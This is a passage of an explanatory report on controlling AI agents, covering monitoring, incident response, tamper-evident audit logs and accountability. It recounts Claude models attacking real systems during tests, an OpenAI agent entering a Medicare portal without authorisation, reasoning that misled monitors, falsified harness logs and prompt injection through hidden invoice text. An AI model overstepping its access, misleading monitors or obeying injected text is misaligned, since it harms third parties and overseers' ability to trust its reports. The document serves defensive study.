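Results also depend heavily on the test. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the approver. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

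The objection is therefore partly right. A guardian agent moves some trust to a component that may deserve it more, but if the company added a third model to check the second, it would still have to decide whether to trust the checker. Pik (2026), writing for the security vendor Backslash, considers a model a better approver than a tired person but still wants fixed controls behind it. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

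The company could let a guardian agent screen routine replies from the agent that answers customers, while the mail system restricts each reply to the address on its case. A support worker would then approve only the replies that promise money and those that the guardian blocks. If the guardian wrongly blocked 0.4% of 5,000 replies a day, she would have 20 extra messages to read each day, which is few enough to read properly.

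## Detecting, stopping and recovering from unintended actions

Some unintended actions will get past the gateway, the guardian agent and the approver. Japan AISI assumes that incidents are inevitable, and would assess AI systems by whether people can see what the systems are doing and contain them when something goes wrong. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the company has to notice, stop the agent, repair the damage and tell anyone affected.

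### What the gateway, the endpoint and the harness record

Telemetry is the records that systems send to security teams as they run. Most of an agent's telemetry comes from the gateway, the harness and the endpoint, which is the machine the agent runs on. The gateway shows what the agent attempted, the endpoint shows the state of the machine, and the harness shows the apparent reason for the agent's actions. Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier twice because the supplier sent the invoice again and the company's gateway doesn't check for duplicates. The gateway's record shows two allowed requests to pay the same supplier. The endpoint's record shows that the agent opened two files and ran nothing unusual. The harness's record contains the instruction, the text the model read and the model's output, which may include a line treating the second invoice as a new bill.

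All three records have gaps. The gateway records refused requests, which can be an early sign that an agent is looking for a way around a rule, but it doesn't record requests that bypass the gateway. If the agent writes a script that contacts the bank directly, the endpoint record may show the new file and the connection, but it can't show what happens inside a cloud service. If a provider runs the harness, the provider may not hand over all of the harness record.

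The harness shows only an apparent reason because a model's written reasoning may not match the cause of its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The prompt ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. The models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that everything they reached was simulated, so the company at first attributed the attacks to that belief.

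In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had rerun one model, Mythos 5, from points in the original record, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Misleading reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss unintended actions. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew what to look for when it ran these tests, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would handle something new. Even so, an alarm should depend mainly on what an agent did, and investigators should treat its reasoning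 as a lead to check.

### Why permitted actions are harder to spot than intrusions

An intruder usually does something the real account holder wouldn't, such as logging in from an unfamiliar country, trying a string of passwords or installing new software, and security tools look for these signs. But when the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, it uses its own credential, from its usual machine, in a system it uses every day. The second payment is wrong only because the task called for one, and most monitoring tools have no record of the task. Agents also vary their steps from run to run, so unusual behaviour is a weaker sign of trouble in an agent than in a conventional program. Saul (2026), who leads the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to work out in advance where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour.

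A company can make these actions easier to spot by recording the task alongside each action. If the gateway's record includes the purpose and limits from the task token, a monitor can look for payments that fall outside the manager's request. The company can also check results. Comparing bank statements with invoices will find a double payment whatever the agent's reason for making it. This long-established accounting check needs no access to the model or the harness, but it finds the mistake only after the money has gone.

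Intrusions are comparatively easy to detect, but they can still go unnoticed. When Anthropic published its account, it had contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything.

### False alarms and the people who read them

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of runs like these and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. Across the runs Anthropic reviewed, it would catch about five of the six and wrongly flag about 1,410 others.

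| Kind of run | Number of runs | Share flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an incident | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Normal | 141,000 | 1% | 1,410 |

Only about one alarm in 262 is genuine. Catching every incident would raise this slightly, to six in 1,416, or one in 236. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 27.

The monitor would almost certainly find the incident that involved four runs, because an alarm on any of them would reveal it. The other two incidents each involved a single run with a 10% chance of escaping detection, so the monitor has about a 19% chance of missing at least one of them.

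These rates are illustrative. The runs were also attack exercises without the usual safeguards, so six in 141,006 is not an estimate of how often an office agent goes wrong. A company that wants to catch duplicate payments and unwanted renewals as well as break-ins will have more genuine cases to find, so a larger share of its alarms will be genuine.

Reading the 1,415 alarms at ten minutes each would take one analyst about 236 hours, or nearly six working weeks. A company whose agents completed that many runs every day would need about 30 analysts just to read the alarms. Those analysts would probably become as inattentive as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

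A second monitor can reduce analysts' work. If it keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and only 1% of the false ones, analysts receive about 14 false alarms and five genuine ones, which they can read in just over three hours. These figures assume that the two monitors' errors are independent. If both monitors read the agent's reasoning, the same sentence could cause both to make an error. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as the bank's record of the payment.

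Anthropic had to automate most of its own review. In August it discovered that its first search had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs such as public internet addresses. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The gap in the first search shows that a monitor's catch rate applies only to the records it receives.

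Reviewing records by machine can also be expensive. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a similar review of about 50 petabytes of data. Most companies have far fewer records, but their budgets for agents should include the cost of checking them.

Triage means deciding which alarms people look at first. Ranking alarms by what the agent could finish before anyone looks is the most useful approach, so a possible payment to a new bank account should come before a hundred unusual file searches. An alarm can automatically pause an action that nobody can reverse. Analysts can also group alarms by cause. If one badly written rule produces 600 of the 1,410 false alarms, someone can dismiss them together and correct the rule.

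### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

When an alarm turns out to be genuine, the company has to stop the agent and, as a separate operation, revoke its authority. Once the agent is stopped, the harness no longer runs the model, so the model proposes no further actions. Revoking the agent's authority means that the payment system and other services no longer accept its credentials.

Stopping the agent leaves its credentials valid, so a thief who has copied its token can keep making payments. Its sub-agents may still be running under their own tokens, and a payment it scheduled for Friday will still go out. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and services. They discussed basing containment on the agent's permissions instead.

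Revoking the credentials leaves the agent running. It may look for a way around a refused payment, as an agent did in Lee and colleagues' tests, or keep changing files that it can reach without a credential. Revocation may also take effect slowly. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. This is another reason to use tokens that last only a few minutes.

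When an agent takes an unintended action, responders rarely know at first whether someone has stolen its credentials or the agent is straying by itself. Revoking the credentials is more urgent in the first case and stopping the agent is more urgent in the second, so a company should build one procedure that does both. The procedure should also cover sub-agents and scheduled actions, and save a copy of the agent's environment before anyone deletes it. Staff then have to deal with what the agent already did, perhaps by asking the bank to recall a payment or restoring records from a backup.

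A company also needs to decide beforehand how much it is willing to shut down. Saul recommends a decision tree that sets out what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Shutting down the invoice agent would delay some payments, but an agent that looks after a hospital's servers might have to keep the ability to restart them.

### The ten practices of October 2026

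The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which define a control incident, cover an incident from start to finish. The examples below come from the practices and the commentary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Give agents the least access they need; limit network connections to a list; build a fast way to terminate agents |
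| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Score severity; run drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, harness, host machine and network; plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests; keep agents away from the logs |
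| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep logs, refused actions and, where an investigation needs them, the model's weights |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop affected runs; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from trusted copies; replay the incident against the new controls |
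| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties; report near-misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The practices build on NIST SP 800-61r3, a guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. NIST first published the guide in 2004, and Nelson says the 2025 revision treats incident response as an integral part of cybersecurity strategy. Most of the table will be familiar to anyone who has handled a security breach. The additions mainly cover incidents that the agent itself causes.

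NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to prepare for agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They also recommend giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. This takes little effort, but none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model could attack.

Monitors need protection from the agents they watch. An agent's output could contain text that attacks the monitor, just as hidden text in an invoice can attack an agent. Operators should therefore have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or shows signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. MeriTalk reports that participants in the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is another reason for automatic shutdown.

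Copies of an agent that share its model and instructions may also share its fault, so the practices call for pausing and investigating similar agents, even those that haven't yet done anything wrong. The National Law Review adds that people should verify key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the one involved. A model from the same family might accept the same bad reasoning.

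If an incident happens while a developer is still training the model, a careless repair could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make that behaviour harder to detect next time. The agencies want recovery procedures that avoid both.

#### What deploying organisations can use

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, so deployers can use only some of the practices. CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards in its description of the audience, quoted by The Vanguard USA. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments used in such tests.

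A company that rents its model can't preserve the model's weights or change how the developer trains it. The company can still record which version ran, keep the harness's logs and records of what the gateway refused, rehearse a shutdown, and replay an incident against corrected rules. It depends on its provider for the rest, so its contract should require the provider to preserve evidence, give prompt notice of incidents and help with investigations.

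#### What victims get

The practices contain less guidance for organisations attacked by somebody else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes co-founded the security vendor Mitiga and has a commercial interest in the problem. The criticism is incomplete, because under the eighth practice operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target. But this helps a victim only if the operator notices the incident and reports it.

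Parnes also objects that the monitoring advice leaves out identity systems. The layers in the third practice do not include them, although the agencies deal with credentials elsewhere. This gap matters to victims because they can't see the attacking agent's harness or gateway. If the agent uses a stolen password, the first sign of it may be in the victims' own login records.

### The Medicare portal

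Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

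The portal's owner took 88 days to learn of the weakness and confirm it.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident, which it found in a retrospective review |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew of the incident but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia found OpenAI's email and confirmed the weakness |

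The longest delay was in detection. A review weeks later can't stop an agent, but a strict list of permitted network destinations could have blocked the connection, and live monitoring might have caught it within hours.

OpenAI's delay in notifying Services Australia is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age, he conceded that it is better to inform people even with partial information, and agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. An early notice can be wrong and may waste the victim's time. But while OpenAI investigated, Services Australia didn't know about the weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

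Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though the earliest dated from April.

OpenAI also sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which was poorly suited to urgent news. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the weakness after the weekend. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The email presented the incident as a security vulnerability, which may have made it look like a routine tip instead of a report that an agent had already got in.

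A first notice could give only the time of the access, the affected system, the weakness the agent used, any credentials it took and a contact for questions. The operator could send a full account later. The recipient needs an address for such reports that someone monitors, including at night and at weekends, and a rule about whom to call. Any company that deploys agents could have to send or receive such a notice.

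By the October hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company had started giving affected parties immediate notices and regular updates, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and on 23 November it tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence about the breach. It plans AI safety legislation in 2027 and has been considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

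Mandatory reporting wouldn't necessarily inform the victim. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) defines an incident report as a formal notification to a designated government body. A law would also have to require direct notice to the affected organisation and set a deadline. A US Senate bill, for example, would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have eliminated most of the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, but none of the weeks before OpenAI discovered the incident.

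## Audit: reconstructing and proving what an agent did

An organisation that learns of an unintended action weeks later, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, has to rely on what its systems recorded at the time. If a supplier complains in November that the invoice agent sent an October payment to the wrong account, the company has to establish what the agent paid, on whose authority and under which rule. It may also have to convince people who have no reason to trust the company.

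A log is a list of events, such as a payment at 10:02. An audit record ties an event to the person who authorised it, the rule that allowed it and the effect it had. An audit is an independent judgement, based on these records, of whether the agent followed the rules. An attestation is a signed claim that others can check, such as a statement from the payment system that it sent $2,000 to a particular account. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may still be false.

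Most companies already have logs. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, points out that these logs typically show that a payment happened but don't link it to the user's request, the approvals or the delegation. A reviewer then can't easily tell whether anyone authorised the payment.

### The record of one payment

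The table shows an audit record for one payment, using the fields that OpenAI recommends as a minimum and a few others.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The finance manager | Authorisation server |
| Task and limits | Task 881: pay this week's approved invoices | Authorisation server |
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 3, with the versions of its model, harness and tools | Agent platform |
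| Action and details | Pay $2,000 to Harlow Paper, account ending 0193, for invoice 4417 | Gateway |
| Rule | Payment policy, version 12, rule 1 | Gateway |
| Decision | Allowed | Gateway |
| Approval | None needed below $10,000 | Gateway |
| Effect | $2,000 sent, with the bank's reference number | Payment system |
| Time and shared reference | 6 October, 10:02:14, reference 881-07 | Every system |

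Several systems write parts of the record, and the shared reference lets a reviewer combine those parts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request it received, rather than the agent's account of it. Each system should also write its part when the event happens, as the compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, an agent that crashes halfway through a task may leave no record of what it had already paid.

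The details of an action matter most in a dispute. The IETF's draft on agent identity lists minimum fields for an audit record, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that these include the requested action without details such as the recipient. If a supplier disputes which account an agent paid, a record with only those fields would confirm that the agent made a payment but omit the account number.

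If the company lowers its approval threshold to $1,000 in November, a reviewer who checks October's payment against the current policy will wrongly find a violation. The company should therefore keep every old version of its policy and have each record name the version that applied. Oswal and Cadeddu do something similar for the definitions of actions, which their customers write and can change.

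### How a hash-linked log reveals tampering

An administrator could still edit the record before anyone reviews it. A common protection uses a hash, a short value calculated from a piece of text that changes if the text changes. In a hash-linked log, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. *Mandato* (2026) gives the usual formula, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ∥ means joining the two, and H is the hash function.

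Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. A much weaker function is enough to show how the links work. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the payment in dollars, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Entry | Payment | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
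| 1 | $2,000 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | $4,500 | 60 | 56 |
| 3 | $1,300 | 56 | 17 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to $450 to hide its size. A checking program recalculates the hash: 10 × 60 + 450 is 1,050, which leaves a remainder of 80. The entry still contains 56, so the check fails at entry 2.

The forger can replace the 56 with 80. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 still lists 56 as the previous hash, so the check fails there. The forger has to rewrite entry 3 with a previous hash of 80 and a new hash of 63. After that, every check inside the log passes. Only someone outside who kept the original final hash, 17, can tell that the log has changed.

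The checking program in *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports which of these checks failed first and looks for gaps in the numbering of entries. It gives operators the latest hash so that they can store it somewhere they can't alter. This is still necessary when entries are signed. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both their database and their signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, and that only a customer holding an earlier copy would have evidence of the change. A company could send the latest hash to its outside auditor every night, so that only the current day's entries could be changed without detection.

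### Missing and false entries

Hash links protect only records that reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Records can go missing by accident. In tests from *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, two programs writing to the same ledger at once lost 9.66% of the records and eight lost 31.32%, with no warning in either case.

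A log can also preserve a false entry intact. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

Gaps also appeared without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls the model had requested. The rejected calls did no harm, but a security team would want to know what an agent tried to do.

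Careful reading is a poor substitute for complete records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers which records looked altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The researchers had much more success with a second account, which a separate program wrote outside the harness. The program recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers then checked each account against the other. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

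The second account has to cover the agent's actions as well as the text the model sends and receives. When the researchers made a harness show the model a false test result, the false result also appeared in the record of the model's traffic. The record of processes still held the test's true exit code, which revealed the discrepancy in all 11 runs where a test had failed. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method may work less well for an agent that runs for days across many systems.

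The company's bank statement already provides a second record of the agent's payments. Comparing it with the agent's log reveals payments missing from the log and logged payments that never took place. For other actions, the company has to arrange a second record, for example by having the customer database keep its own list of who opened which customer's file.

### *Auditable Agents*

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, first published April 2026) sets out what a reviewer needs to reach a defensible verdict. Accountability means that someone can determine whether an agent complied and who was responsible. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of determining it. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, and they divide auditability into five dimensions.

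| Dimension | Reviewer's question | How the invoice agent's record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a payment but not the account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits two refused attempts before the payment |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the second signature |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names a sub-agent but not the manager who started the task |
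| Evidence integrity | Can the reviewer trust the record? | An administrator could have edited it |

Each dimension has its own measures. Two measures of action recoverability are the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions. If an agent makes ten payments, nine appear in the log, and each of the nine has six of the eight fields a reviewer needs, the scores are 90% and 75%. Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-linked and signed.

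An organisation sets a minimum score for each dimension, and its system counts as auditable if it meets them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high to set the minimums, so two companies could call very different systems auditable. The top level of integrity also needs careful interpretation, because Dai and colleagues' results show that a well-protected record can still be incomplete.

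A simple proof in the paper shows that if a rule depends on a field that appears nowhere in the records, nobody can determine from them whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the company logged. Before deployment, a company can therefore list the fields each rule needs and add any missing ones to its logs.

#### Detect, enforce and recover

Nian and colleagues group the mechanisms that support auditing by when they operate. Detection examines code and settings before deployment, so it can find a payment tool that keeps no log but can't show what an agent will do. Enforcement intercepts actions as the agent runs, so the program that blocks a payment can also record the attempt. Recovery reconstructs what happened from surviving evidence, but can't restore a field that nobody captured. The paper supports each group with results from a tool that members of the team developed.

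A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from the model accounted for 64%. This is weak evidence about auditability because the scan measured security flaws, not missing records. The count may also be too high. When the team used a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the false-positive rate may be lower for other projects.

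The enforcement results are stronger. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-linked records, blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, a program that misses about 6% of similar attacks could still block all 48 chosen for the test. The speed results are more informative. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, which suggests that a company can keep good records without noticeably slowing its agents. Aegis recorded which agent acted but only part of the delegation chain behind it.

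The recovery method hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, then uses them to work out which agent wrote what after the logs are lost. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and it scored 0.912 to 0.949 out of 1 for recovering the order in which agents contributed. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, it attributed 21.51% to 24.45% correctly. Other methods managed at most 4.17%, but even the higher rate is too low to blame a particular agent for anything. A company that rents its model would probably need the provider to add the signals.

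Nian and colleagues haven't yet combined the three into a complete audit of a working system.

### Testing a claim against the records

Zhao's paper, a follow-up to *Auditable Agents*, applies the same ideas to the general claims that companies make about their agents, such as that a person approves every external email. Before anyone can check such a claim, the company has to state the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and how the reviewer will decide. The reviewer can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or can't settle it.

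In Zhao's hypothetical case, the policy covers emails with attachments that an agent sends outside the firm in March. Each email needs prior approval for its recipient and attachment, recorded by the authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that the user clicked to confirm, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the server has no record of approval. If the server's records are complete, this email contradicts the claim that the agent complied with the policy throughout March.

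Elsewhere in the case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The server has no record of approval for the fourth. The reviewer still can't count it as a violation by the agent, because a person may have used the account.

Supporting the claim that an agent sent only approved emails in March takes much more evidence than contradicting it. If the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log, that log could be identical to one from an agent that sent only approved emails. A reviewer who has only the log can't distinguish the two cases, and therefore needs an independent record that would have shown the missing email.

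Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from the log but never invent them. The falsified records in Dai and colleagues' work show why a reviewer shouldn't rely on this assumption. The reviewer should look for missing entries and also seek outside confirmation of the entries that are there.

### Why the agent did it

Records often include the reasoning a model wrote before it acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture this reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. Such a record proves that the model wrote the reasoning, but not that the stated reason caused the action. Anthropic found this when it had to withdraw its first explanation of why its models attacked real systems.

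Reviewers can easily overestimate how much of the evidence in an agent's records is independent of the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues asked three models to examine such records and identify the independent evidence. The models overstated its share by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

Investigators can test an agent's stated reason for an action by rerunning the task under changed conditions. Suppose the invoice agent pays a resent invoice and writes that it mistook it for a new one. The company could repeat the task many times on a test system, with the invoice clearly marked as a duplicate in half the runs. If the agent pays just as often when the invoice is marked, that mistake probably doesn't explain the payments. The test requires the same version of the model, and it can show how the agent tends to behave but can't establish why it made the original payment.

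An auditor often doesn't need to know why an agent paid twice, because the bank statement shows both payments. The cause matters more to the engineers who have to prevent another double payment. Records of human decisions have a similar limit. Zhao notes that a record of approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

A full record of prompts would help auditors and engineers, but prompts can contain customers' medical details, employees' complaints and passwords pasted in by mistake. OpenAI warns that keeping prompts can create privacy obligations. A store of everything a company's agents have read would also be a valuable target for a thief. OpenAI advises preserving the references and decisions that reviewers need, and minimising or redacting sensitive content.

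A log can store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. *Mandato* uses this method so that a company can disclose the value later without keeping personal data in its log. If a supplier disputes an account number, the company takes the number from its payment files and shows that it produces the recorded hash. The program should combine the number with a long random value before hashing it, because a thief could otherwise hash every possible account number until one matched.

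*aiAuthZ* lets an operator delete the content of log entries without breaking the log's hash chain. It encrypts each entry's content separately and calculates the chain from a digest of the content, not from the encrypted copy. After the retention period, the operator erases the encrypted copy. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that a decision was made and its outcome.

Nobody can re-examine what the operator has erased. If a reviewer later wonders whether hidden text misled the agent, the hash of a deleted prompt won't show what the prompt contained. A company could delete full prompts after a few weeks, keep the fields its rules depend on for several years, and suspend deletion when it opens an investigation. Nian and colleagues leave open the question of which privacy measures preserve enough detail for a proper audit.

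### Who should do the auditing

A security team that runs the controls should not also audit them. Suppose the team wrote the gateway's rules and forgot a check for duplicate invoices. If it audits the agent's payments against those rules, it will find that every payment complied, including the ones the agent made twice. An outsider who starts from what the finance department wanted is more likely to notice the missing rule. The team also has a reason to prefer a favourable result. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty, which keeps one person from both ordering goods and paying for them, applies here.

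The same concern applies to whoever keeps the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow one organisation to fill several roles, but warn that a recorder running in the agent's host process might collude with the agent. To reduce this risk, they suggest using an independent recorder or registering records in an outside log that issues receipts. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export records and check them with a separate tool, without involving the vendor. The export must also state whether it covers the whole period, and default to "no" when the system can't determine this, a requirement their software once failed to meet.

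People who know the system well enough to audit it often work in the team that built it, so they are not independent. The security team can still test its controls, collect the evidence and explain how the system works, but internal auditors who report to someone else, or an outside firm, should make the judgement. A small company might ask its accountants to check a sample of the agent's payments along with the rest of the books.

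### What outside audits cover

Outside auditors already examine organisations that use or supply agents, but mostly not at the level of individual actions. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, check that the organisation has suitable processes, for instance for assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

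Both can help a company choose a provider. A SOC 2 report might show that the provider removes former employees' access promptly and protects its customers' data, but it covers only the controls within its scope. Neither document would by itself prove that the invoice agent paid the right suppliers in October.

A certificate for a particular agent comes closer, but it covers only the tested configuration. A customer that connects a certified agent to its own payment system, with its own permissions and rules, creates a new configuration. Zhao recommends that a reviewer confirm that the versions of the model, tools and controls in the agent's records match the documented ones. Shared templates for this documentation are still incomplete. According to Zhao, NIST's drafts cover models and datasets but leave whole systems to future work.

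Illinois SB 315 and the White House accord of September 2026 concern companies that develop models rather than organisations that deploy agents, so they do not fill this gap.

A deploying organisation can commission a more specific audit itself, for example by asking an outside firm to test the claim that the invoice agent paid only approved invoices, once each, between 1 and 31 October. The firm would need the bank's statements and the authorisation server's records as well as the agent's log. If a provider holds any of these, the contract has to cover access to them. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether an auditor of the buyer's choosing can see it.

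## Accountability: who answers for an agent's actions

An audit may find that the invoice agent paid the wrong account, and identify who started the task and which rule allowed the payment, but the company still has to decide who answers for it. A person is accountable for an agent's action if they must explain it to someone entitled to ask, and must accept consequences such as repairing the harm or giving up control of the agent. This definition is stricter than Nian and colleagues', which requires only that someone can determine whether the agent complied and who was responsible.

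Accountability for an agent's action means having to answer for it, which is different from causation, legal liability and traceability. Causation is about which events and choices produced the action. The head of accounts payable may have to answer for a payment that the agent made while she was on holiday. Liability is a duty to pay compensation or a penalty that a court or regulator can enforce, and a company can be liable for a loss even if its logs are too poor to show how the loss happened. An action is traceable if the records connect it to an agent, a principal and a rule. Even if the log is perfect, nobody is accountable if the company never decided who must act on it.

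### One payment and four parties

Suppose the company rents its invoice agent from a software vendor, which built the harness and uses another firm's model. A thief intercepts a genuine $9,000 invoice from Harlow Paper and adds hidden text with a new bank account. The finance manager forwards the invoice without reading it and asks the agent to pay it today, and the agent pays the thief.

| Party | Part in the payment | Could it have prevented the payment? | What it should answer for |
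|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager (user) | Forwarded the invoice unread | Perhaps, though she might not have seen the hidden text | Skipping the check that her job requires |
| Head of accounts payable (agent owner) | Let the agent pay accounts missing from the supplier's record | Yes | The agent's permissions |
| Software vendor | Switched off a warning about changed bank details in its last update | Probably, if someone had read the warning | Removing a safeguard without clear notice |
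| Model provider | Supplied a model that followed the hidden text | Not reliably, since prompt injection has no known cure | Its claims about how well the model resists such attacks |

All four contributed, as did the thief, so the company can't use causation alone to decide whom to ask for an explanation. A more useful test is who had the authority and the means to prevent the payment at a reasonable cost. Here that is mainly the agent owner, who could have limited payments to known accounts. If she had asked for that limit and an executive had refused to fund it, the executive should answer for the refusal.

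The audit record lists the finance manager as principal because she started the task. She has the least control over how the agent works, but anyone who reads the record as a list of culprits would blame her.

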